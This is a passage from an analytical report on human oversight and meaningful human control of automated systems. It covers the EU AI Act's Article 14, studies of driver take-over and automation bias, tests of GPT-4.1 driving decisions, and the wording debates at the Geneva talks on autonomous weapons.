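Governments have to decide which weapons to buy and which cars to allow on the road, so they can't leave thresholds open as researchers can. Firlej and Taeihagh compared how the US Department of Defense and Department of Transportation approached human control in public documents from 2012 to 2018. They distinguished direct control, which concerns how far a machine depends on a person (for instance, whether an operator can override it), from indirect control, which concerns how much people can trust the machine's performance.

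On paper, the departments took opposite positions. The defence directive kept a role for human judgement, while the transport department, in its 2018 policy document AV 3.0, no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needs a human driver. Many states still wanted a human to keep control, and some passed laws calling for safety drivers. Firlej and Taeihagh noted a similar contrast in public debate, where people mostly discuss autonomous weapons with fear and autonomous cars with hope.

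The defence policy required less direct control than this contrast suggests. American officials avoided the word "control" because it might imply constant human input, and the directive's testing requirements are mostly forms of indirect control. A carmaker could offer the same kind of test evidence for a car without a steering wheel. Firlej and Taeihagh studied how officials defined control but did not assess whether the measures worked. Some military rules that might have added detail were classified.

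Their distinction is useful to a regulator, although "human control" is a loose name for the second kind, because people can have good reason to trust a machine that nobody can stop. Separate requirements for reliability and for the power to intervene would prevent a high score on one from hiding the absence of the other.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a general legal duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop such systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, which reproduces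 the text, the system must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- properly understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

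Much of Article 14 resembles the four properties. Understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to compatible representations, while overriding and stopping it correspond to ability and authority. Article 14 has no direct counterpart to the links between the system's actions and people aware of their moral responsibility, although other articles require logs and technical documentation.

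| Question | What the Act provides | What a technical standard could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The provider builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Which staff carry out which tasks |
| What is required? | The five abilities listed above | Interface tests and the content of training |
| At what threshold? | Measures "commensurate with the risks" | Time limits, or the share of errors that overseers must catch |
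| Shown by what evidence? | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which providers of hiring software carry out themselves | Test methods and the form of the records |
| With what consequence? | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Nothing, since only legislation can set penalties |

The article's only exact number is in its rule for certain biometric identification systems, which requires at least two competent people to each verify a match before the deployer acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. An inspector can easily check that two people signed, but it is harder to check that the people overseeing a system "properly understand" it.

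Lawmakers left the missing detail to harmonised standards, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may also prove compliance in other ways.

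The work is late. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up a joint committee for it in June 2021, and in October 2025 they adopted an exceptional measure to speed it up. A draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. A company that spots a badly chosen threshold may also have to work with it for one edition.

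The draft standard on human oversight did not reach its enquiry until August 2026. The German standards body's page for the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October as the deadline for comments. A companion standard, CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), was further along, but its catalogue entry still listed it as not harmonised after its vote closed in June.

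Even a finished oversight standard may contain few numbers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector, and a standard that covers both hiring software and medical devices can hardly set one reaction time for both. It is more likely to explain how providers should choose and justify their own thresholds. Providers would then settle much of what the Act leaves open, and an inspector could at least examine the reasoning in their files.

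The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Without the postponement, companies would have had to guess what "effective" oversight meant and could have been fined for guessing wrong.

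The Act will have little direct effect on weapons or cars, the technologies at the centre of the debate about meaningful human control. It exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the Act's preamble describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If a police force used a military system for civilian work, the exemption would not cover that use.

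Cars are largely outside the Act for a more practical reason. The EU already approves vehicle models under separate laws, which are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the Omnibus that AI systems covered by that section are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act. They expect the separate laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", so a version of Article 14 may still apply to cars.

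### For and against precision

Some critics doubt that the concept is ready to be turned into requirements. The philosopher Scott Robbins has argued that meaningful human control has many meanings, not all of them compatible. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite him when they report that it has no universally accepted definition, and their own chapter illustrates the difficulty. They hold that in high-risk operations, such as deploying autonomous weapons, AI must only support humans, who make the final decision. A weapon that chooses its own targets after launch could never meet that standard. Yet Liu and Xu credit the concept to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose account allows people to control a weapon from a distance in time and space.

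A legislature can avoid this problem by defining its terms for one law, as the AI Act does with "provider" and "deployer". It can also use a different phrase, as Article 14 does with "human oversight". Both are harder in negotiations between states, where a shared phrase may be all the parties agree on and a precise definition could end the agreement.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic has argued that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for, and that they must do so before anyone can decide how to implement it. For example, if the purpose is safety, a regulator should require a stop button only where stopping prevents more harm than it causes. If the purpose is to give victims someone who can answer to them, a record of who decided matters more than the button. If human dignity requires a person to make each decision to kill, the power to cancel a machine's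 decision is not enough.

Article 14 partly meets her demand, because it names the risks that oversight should reduce. Its stated aims do not include responsibility, so a provider could comply fully and still leave it unclear who answers for a bad decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues were concerned with responsibility from the start, which helps to explain why they, unlike Article 14, require links to particular people.

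The engineer Mary Cummings questions whether human control is the right goal. As Calvert describes her argument, people make mistakes when they work with automation, and machines outperform them at various tasks, so regulators should certify machines for those tasks. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised by the certifier. This reply keeps the term but removes much of its meaning, because if a certificate is enough, a weapon that nobody can stop might be under meaningful human control. That is far from what Article 36 asked for. Certification also needs its own pass mark, and Calvert notes that engineers lack established methods for testing such systems rigorously.

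A more practical worry is that precise tests encourage box-ticking. If a rule required managers to spend at least 60 seconds on each job application, some would leave the page open for 60 seconds and then click "approve". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking.

Vague duties have the same weakness, since a company can name someone overseer and call the arrangement effective. A well-chosen test can make this harder by measuring whether the overseer catches mistakes. An inspector could slip 50 applications with known wrong scores into a month's work and require the manager to catch at least 45. The inspector would also need to limit how many correct scores the manager may overturn, or the manager could pass by rejecting everything. Such a test covers only the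 kinds of error the inspector plants, but a manager who just clicks "approve" would fail it.

Precise rules can also vary with the situation. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Calvert also reviews, proposed if-then rules for weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon operates, and the "then" part sets the human's role. If a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, in a sufficiently structured setting, then a supervisor who can override it is enough. A stricter rule for a weapon that attacks people in a town might require a person to choose each target. States could still disagree about what counts as "sufficiently structured", but that question is much narrower than what counts as "meaningful".

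Crootof, who proposed the idea of war torts, takes a middle position. She argues for a legal minimum based on existing humanitarian law, with the details left open. An open phrase like "meaningful human control" can attract wide support and adapt to new weapons, but without a minimum, a state could interpret it in a way that weakens civilians' existing protections.

In the EU, regulators and courts will fill in the details of Article 14 as they apply it to particular products, and the standards committee can tighten a threshold in a new edition without amending the Act. If a weapons treaty leaves details open, they may remain unsettled, because armed forces mostly review their own weapons.

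## Experiments on whether people have control

Many of the missing thresholds concern people, such as how long a driver needs to take over or how many of a machine's mistakes an overseer can catch. Analysing the concept of control cannot supply these numbers. Researchers have started to measure control in drivers, driving software and people who receive advice from machines. Some studies ask people how much control they feel they have, which may differ from how much they actually have.

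### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reused interviews with people who were trying out a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Of 103 interviews, 99 were usable. A search program picked out passages in which a driver mentioned a task such as braking close to a word about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they treated as a sign of tracking. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

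| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

No driver reported feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. But drivers still felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages about safety in which it did something else. One felt safe with good reason, because they almost always kept a foot on the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking, so they still had control. Another watched the car move into a lane that didn't look faster, saw ten seconds later that it was, and concluded that the car made clever choices. This driver felt safe because of the car's record, not because of any power over it.

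Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed the same interviews, this time looking at safety features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. They found no passage in which a driver felt positive about a feature that failed to work as Tesla described. The two results are compatible, because drivers may forgive an odd lane change more easily than a failure of emergency braking.

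The 2025 analysis also examined tracing by checking whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to act and accepted responsibility. It found that they followed the safety instructions inconsistently. The researchers assessed the driver because Tesla's own guidelines make the driver responsible. A regulator would want to question that reasoning, since a company can assign responsibility to people who are badly placed to carry it.

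In both analyses, the evidence about the car and about the driver's feelings comes from the driver's own account. Some of the agreement between the two may just mean that people tell consistent stories. The drivers were also volunteers, mostly from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected them for the test programme partly by their safety scores. The interviews can help a regulator decide which failures to test for, but not how well a system must perform to pass.

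### Two ways to share a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, describes a driving-simulator experiment that measured felt control and actual control separately so that the two could be compared. The 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. The drivers had no pedals, so they could influence the car only by steering.

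The experiment compared shared steering with traded steering. With shared steering, the driver and the software both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel the software pushing. With traded steering, only one of them is in charge at a time. The driver takes full control by turning the wheel with slightly more than a minimal force, and the software gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

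Each person drove four trials with each arrangement. In every trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might fail and that they would need to step in. After each trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Five came from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, and the other two concerned safety and trust.

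The researchers predicted 15 links between the ratings and the drivers' behaviour, but confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the software pushed harder against each other. The software followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore improve this rating by softening the steering, without making the car respond to anyone's reasons.

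The researchers also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested 15 predictions. A cautious correction for that many tests would lower the cut-off for significance from 0.05 to about 0.003. The result about feeling understood (p = 0.001) would still be significant, but the one about reaction times would not.

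If the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control, which counts against the explanation that drivers who felt in control became complacent and reacted late. The study suggests instead that reacting late may require a large movement, which feels more like being in charge than the slight correction needed after an early reaction. Either way, a regulator should not accept drivers' ratings as proof of control because, according to the study, people may feel in control when they have little ability to affect the outcome.

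Drivers with shared steering reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist than drivers with traded steering. The difference in reaction times may be partly due to how the study defined them. With shared steering, timing ended when the driver's force began to oppose the software's, whereas with traded steering it ended when the driver gained authority. The difference in margin does not have this problem, but it was less decisive.

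Drivers felt highly responsible under both arrangements. The study infers that telling people they were responsible was enough for them to accept responsibility, even where the system's limits may have made it hard to fulfil. This weakens any test of tracing that relies on what drivers say, because a manufacturer could make drivers feel responsible by stating in the manual that they are.

Suryana's dissertation includes a version of the experiment as a chapter. He concludes that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing on their own. In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, he also claims that operators will keep feeling responsible only if the situation still seems potentially hazardous. If he is right, drivers of a very safe car would struggle to keep feeling responsible, and a regulator would have to choose between safety and that sense of responsibility.

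The study proposes that manufacturers submit such experiments as evidence for type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before sale. An authority could then ask for a new design or more training if the results were poor. The staged failure suits this purpose because an inspector could repeat it and measure how close the car came to the motorcyclist. The experiment does not establish how close is too close, and results from 24 young people at one university could not be used to set that limit for the driving public.

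### How long drivers need to take over

Reaction times seem easier to turn into a rule, and researchers have collected far more data on them. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the alert.

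A regulator could not set the warning time at the average, because many drivers need longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers varied more in conditions with longer average times, so the slowest drivers are furthest from the average in the conditions that are already hardest. A usable rule would have to be based on slower drivers. For example, it could require enough warning for 99 out of 100 drivers, tested while they do the most distracting activity the manufacturer allows.

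The slowest takeover times are hard to measure. In an earlier simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some would probably have been quicker in an emergency, so these times partly reflect how quickly drivers chose to act, while a safety rule should depend mainly on how quickly they can act. The 10 seconds that a UN rule gives drivers is well above the average in the meta-analysis but below the slowest times in this experiment.

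Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after automation switched off before their steering became stable. The driver in the Xiaomi crash took over much faster than the meta-analysis average, according to the company's log, but the car still hit the barrier. She would have passed a test that measured only how quickly she took the wheel, so inspectors should also check whether drivers avoid the hazard.

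Drivers can respond quickly to an alert without paying attention. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with the system on, they received more than 3,800 reminders to pay attention and typically responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel. As the weeks passed, they learned that a nudge was enough. They let fewer reminders escalate into stronger warnings but spent more time on other activities.

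Take-over studies therefore come closest to providing a threshold that a regulator could adopt, as long as the car gives a warning. They are less useful for silent failures like those in the Delft simulator, where the driver gets no warning and must first notice that something is wrong.

### Scoring the car's decisions

So far these experiments have measured drivers, but tracking also concerns how the car responds to everybody else. The scoring method that Suryana and colleagues tried on a simulated car behind a slow cyclist gave one reason each to a policymaker, a driver and the cyclist. The full formula allows any number of people, each with several reasons:

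S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T)

Here wᵢ is the weight of person i, Fᵢⱼ(T) is manoeuvre T's average score for that person's reason j, and aᵢⱼ is how important that reason is to them. B(w) is the penalty for unequal weights. If one of three people has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, B falls from 1 to 0.487.

Suryana and colleagues point out that an analyst can also work backwards from a car's choice to the weights that could have produced it. This might be more useful to a regulator than the score. If a car repeatedly passed cyclists with a small gap, the regulator could ask the manufacturer why the car drove as though the cyclist's reasons hardly counted. The analyst could only infer a range of possible weights, since many sets of weights favour the same manoeuvre.

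In a companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) made the simulated car look for a new path whenever anybody's score fell below 0.7. The driver's score starts to fall once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 metres, and falls further once it has stayed that close for 5 seconds. Without this rule, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the rule, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the other lane, overtook and arrived after 18 seconds.

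Some of these numbers affect the timing of the alarm much more than others. According to the formula, the driver's score after t seconds of close following is e^(−0.2(t − 10)) for t above 10. Lowering the alarm level from 0.7 to 0.5 would delay the alarm by less than two seconds, while raising the driver's assumed patience from 10 seconds to 20 would delay it by ten. A regulator who fixed the alarm level but let the manufacturer choose the patience would therefore have very little control over when the alarm sounds.

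If the formula measures distance in metres, the policymaker's score falls so gradually that the car can be about 1.8 metres over the centre line, roughly half the width of a 3.5-metre lane, before it sets off the policymaker's alarm.

Suryana and colleagues took the distances and times from earlier research on cyclists and drivers, and propose using more data from people to set the thresholds. Code determined whether the simulated cyclist was "satisfied", and nobody rated the simulated car's behaviour, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score matches what a real cyclist or passenger would feel.

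### Giving reasons to a driving model

The scoring method needs a set of possible manoeuvres to compare. Some newer driving software uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Their internal steps are hard to inspect. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested such models by giving them reasons and observing whether their decisions changed.

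The researchers tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 30 times with each set of instructions. Each model received a picture of a road with a cyclist ahead and a description of speeds and distances. The car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds, the markings prohibited overtaking and the opposite lane was empty. The model had to choose between staying behind and overtaking. In earlier interviews, most experts had favoured overtaking here.

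The researchers first told the model only that it made decisions for an automated vehicle. They then added 13 kinds of reasons from the expert interviews, including safety, legality, comfort, efficiency and fairness. They told the model to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other reasons against each other. In some versions, they also asked it to reason step by step, or to compare the benefits and risks of both options before choosing. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model overtook.

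| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons and step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons and comparison of both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Asking for more reasoning without supplying the reasons had no effect, and the models still stayed behind every time.

For a second test, the researchers used the largest model and instructed it to compare both options. They added an oncoming car and varied five factors: how soon the two cars would meet, whether another vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation short. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times and estimated how each factor changed the chance of overtaking.

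| Situation | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

A tracking test should look for responses like the model's response to the oncoming car, because a larger gap is a good reason to be more willing to overtake. The other results are less reassuring. The model became more cautious when the passenger was in a hurry, although the researchers expected urgency to encourage overtaking. The time spent behind the cyclist made no clear difference, although it was supposed to represent the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's impatience.

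Limiting the length of the model's explanation almost eliminated overtaking when a car was approaching, although nobody would consider that length a reason for or against overtaking. In a smaller test with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs with unlimited explanations and in none with short ones. With no oncoming car, it overtook in 23 runs with unlimited explanations and 29 with short ones. So with unlimited explanations, the model was at least as likely to overtake when a car was coming as when the road was empty.

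Suryana and colleagues counted the 28 decisions to overtake as agreement with the experts. But the experts had judged a road with an empty opposite lane, so their advice is a poor guide to what the model should do when a car is approaching. The long answers were also too slow to use, taking almost 20 seconds on average in that test, more than twice the time before the two cars would meet. The researchers used short explanations when they connected the model to a driving simulator. There, the car overtook on the empty road and waited when another car was coming.

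The experiment shows that adding the list of reasons changed the models' decisions, but not that the models weighed those reasons. All 13 kinds of reason always appeared together, and no version contained an equally long list of irrelevant considerations. The list might have worked mainly as permission to break a rule that the models otherwise followed. The researchers had also selected the instructions that most often produced the experts' answer, which makes later agreement with the experts less impressive. They say that their evidence concerns behaviour and does not reveal how the model uses reasons internally.

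The written explanations also do not reveal what led to the model's decision. In all 360 that the researchers checked, the model acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal, which shows that it could state the law. A passenger who reads such an explanation may feel that the car understands her reasons when it doesn't.

A carmaker could replace the 13 reasons on the list with others, and a model that follows any list it receives is responding to whoever wrote it. This is not necessarily a failure of tracking, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows designers' reasons to count. But approval would have to cover the exact instructions as well as the model, and the manufacturer would need new approval to change either.

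A regulator could adopt the study's method of changing one fact at a time and counting decisions, but the study provides no pass mark, and the regulator would need many more runs. If a model never overtakes dangerously in 30 runs, its true rate of doing so could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The results apply only to the models tested, which newer ones were already replacing. The researchers left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and limited access.

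### Deference to a machine's advice

In the weapons debate, human control often means that a person must approve what a machine recommends. This works only if people reject bad recommendations. Automation bias makes them less likely to do so, and it has contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. Its operators could have held their fire, but they shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members.

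Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied deference to AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

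This result casts doubt on the idea that a short course would make operators more critical. The experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, so it does not prove that training causes deference. But a rule that required only "basic AI training" could leave operators at the point on the curve where they trust the machine too much. An authority would do better to test whether the training reduces errors.

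In Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants saw brief images, identified the people in them as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was uninformative, and participants made the final decision. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

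Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. It depended on whether the robot had agreed with them, although its agreement had no bearing on whether they were right. An operator who says she was sure of a target therefore cannot show that she judged it independently, because her certainty may have come from the machine.

Neither experiment used a sample of professional soldiers, and nobody could die from a wrong answer. Trained crews who face punishment for mistakes may defer less to the system, while crews under time pressure may defer more, so the figures are unsuitable as legal limits. But an army could run the same kind of test on its own operators, using realistic equipment and deliberately wrong recommendations, and measure how many of those recommendations they reject. It would still have to decide how many missed errors to tolerate when each one could lead to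 an attack on civilians.

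## How the Geneva weapons talks changed the wording

States have not agreed on any numerical standard for human control of weapons, such as how many errors an army may tolerate. For more than a decade, their diplomats in Geneva have been working on the more basic problem of describing the human's role in words that every government will accept. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

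The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, later took over. The Red Cross, campaigners and academics can attend and comment but have no say in the group's decisions.

### From individual attacks to human-machine interaction

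In 2013, Article 36 proposed meaningful human control over each individual attack but left "meaningful" undefined. Many states adopted the phrase, but the United States did not. In a 2018 working paper, its delegation argued that focusing on control could obscure the real aim, which was for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That aim resembles the tracking condition, except that only the military's own reasons count.

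In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which used the phrase "meaningful human control". Under one principle, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under another, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that weapons comply with international law, but it may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. The amount of interaction needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

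Supporters of the original phrase lost the link to individual attacks. If interaction can happen at any stage, a decision that an engineer made years earlier might count as interaction. But they gained a text that the United States and Russia had both endorsed, and delegations kept using it. In September 2026, American delegates cited the group's 2019 report in support of three of their drafting proposals, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. In one of the cited passages, the group accepted that people may need to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible.

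### Context-appropriate judgement and control

In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a working draft that delegates called the rolling text.

The draft of November 2024 restored the reference to control. It would have banned autonomous weapons that lacked "context-appropriate human control and judgement", as Digital Watch records. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that every use of a weapon must reach, whereas "context-appropriate" implies only that the amount of control should suit the situation. There is a good case for letting the amount vary, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules do, but Sri Lanka later objected that armies could cite the operational context whenever they wanted to lower the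 threshold.

In September 2025, delegates were still arguing about what the phrase meant, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants a treaty. At that session, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of negotiating from the text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer banned weapons without human control. Instead, it described judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that weapons comply with international law, and listed measures through which states "should" secure them. The remaining prohibitions covered weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law anyway, such as those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The 2025 wording would therefore not ban a weapon that ran without human control but never broke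 the law, which the 2024 wording would have banned.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported from a January briefing that the chair had also moved the phrase out of the section on existing law. The move made the phrase easier to accept for states that regard control as a way of obeying the law, not as a legal duty in itself. Australia, Israel and, broadly, the United States take this view. The US directive refers to judgement, not control. At the March 2026 session, US delegates again refused fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

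### Where to put the word "human"

By the summer of 2026, the main sentence no longer included "context-appropriate" either. The draft now required "human judgement and control" to uphold compliance with the law, and added that this did not mean constant direct control. In August the chair suggested reordering the phrase as "control and human judgement", which would make "human" clearly apply only to judgement.

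The United Nations transcript shows that delegates spent much of the afternoon of 1 September on this change. Israel wanted it because the older phrase "strongly invites" people to think of a human supervising the weapon throughout its operation. People could also exercise judgement when designing the weapon, planning a mission or deciding to switch it on. Britain argued that it is the judgement that must stay human, and that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls armed forces need. Geofencing, for example, can restrain a drone without anybody acting at the time.

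Pakistan replied that people set such boundaries, choose the target profile and decide how long the weapon may run. It worried that if the text said "control" without "human", somebody could conclude that a machine might control itself. The worry was plausible, because the same afternoon Finland's delegate, while making a different point, said that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack.

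Sri Lanka objected that a commander's intent and knowledge would be much harder to prove in prosecutions if control became a purely technical exercise. China wanted to return to the older word order because it regards human control as the core of the provision. Norway called the older phrase "already a major concession", and Belgium recalled that many delegations, including its own, had started from meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked that week for "human" to be linked to both nouns.

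Several of these states were still willing to accept the new order because, as Greece explained, the next sentence in the chair's version specified that human beings exercise the control. The reversal gives up little as long as that sentence stays, but Pakistan's complaint would be strong without it.

### Is a decision before launch enough?

Much therefore depended on the next sentence, which caused more trouble than the word order. In the chair's version, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law.

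Delegations on both sides disliked the proviso, for opposite reasons. Israel thought it might require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which in its view the law does not require. Norway and Pakistan thought it required too little. Pakistan's delegate thought a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the law also requires constant care for civilians during military operations, which can mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change.

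Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that nobody can intervene usefully in an air-defence system when threats arrive within seconds, and Finland objected that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that somebody be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law calls for one. This reading is sensible, but it doesn't settle what an army should do with a weapon that has lost its radio link.

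The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, took a position between the two camps. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon, but said that people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC said this requirement followed from existing rules and was not a new standard. The requirement keeps the focus on the specific attack that Article 36 asked for in 2013, but a commander could meet it by restricting beforehand where and for how long a weapon operates. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) had also urged states not to weaken the text's definition of an autonomous weapon, because everything else depends on it.

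The American position was less permissive than its critics sometimes suggest. Its delegate said that armed forces attacking with these weapons always need a responsible chain of human command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. He objected to one draft measure because it required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, whereas the law requires them to do so where necessary. But he wanted to require the power to intervene in or deactivate a weapon only "to the extent feasible".

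### The last two days

The chair circulated a new draft on Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. He had removed a paragraph that, in the December version, required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He preferred to leave the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward.

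On the Friday, Türkiye put its understanding of the text on record before the group adopted it without a vote that evening. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "control and human judgement" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. The delegate also said that "must" bound each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. This reservation has practical consequences because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. The delegate added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

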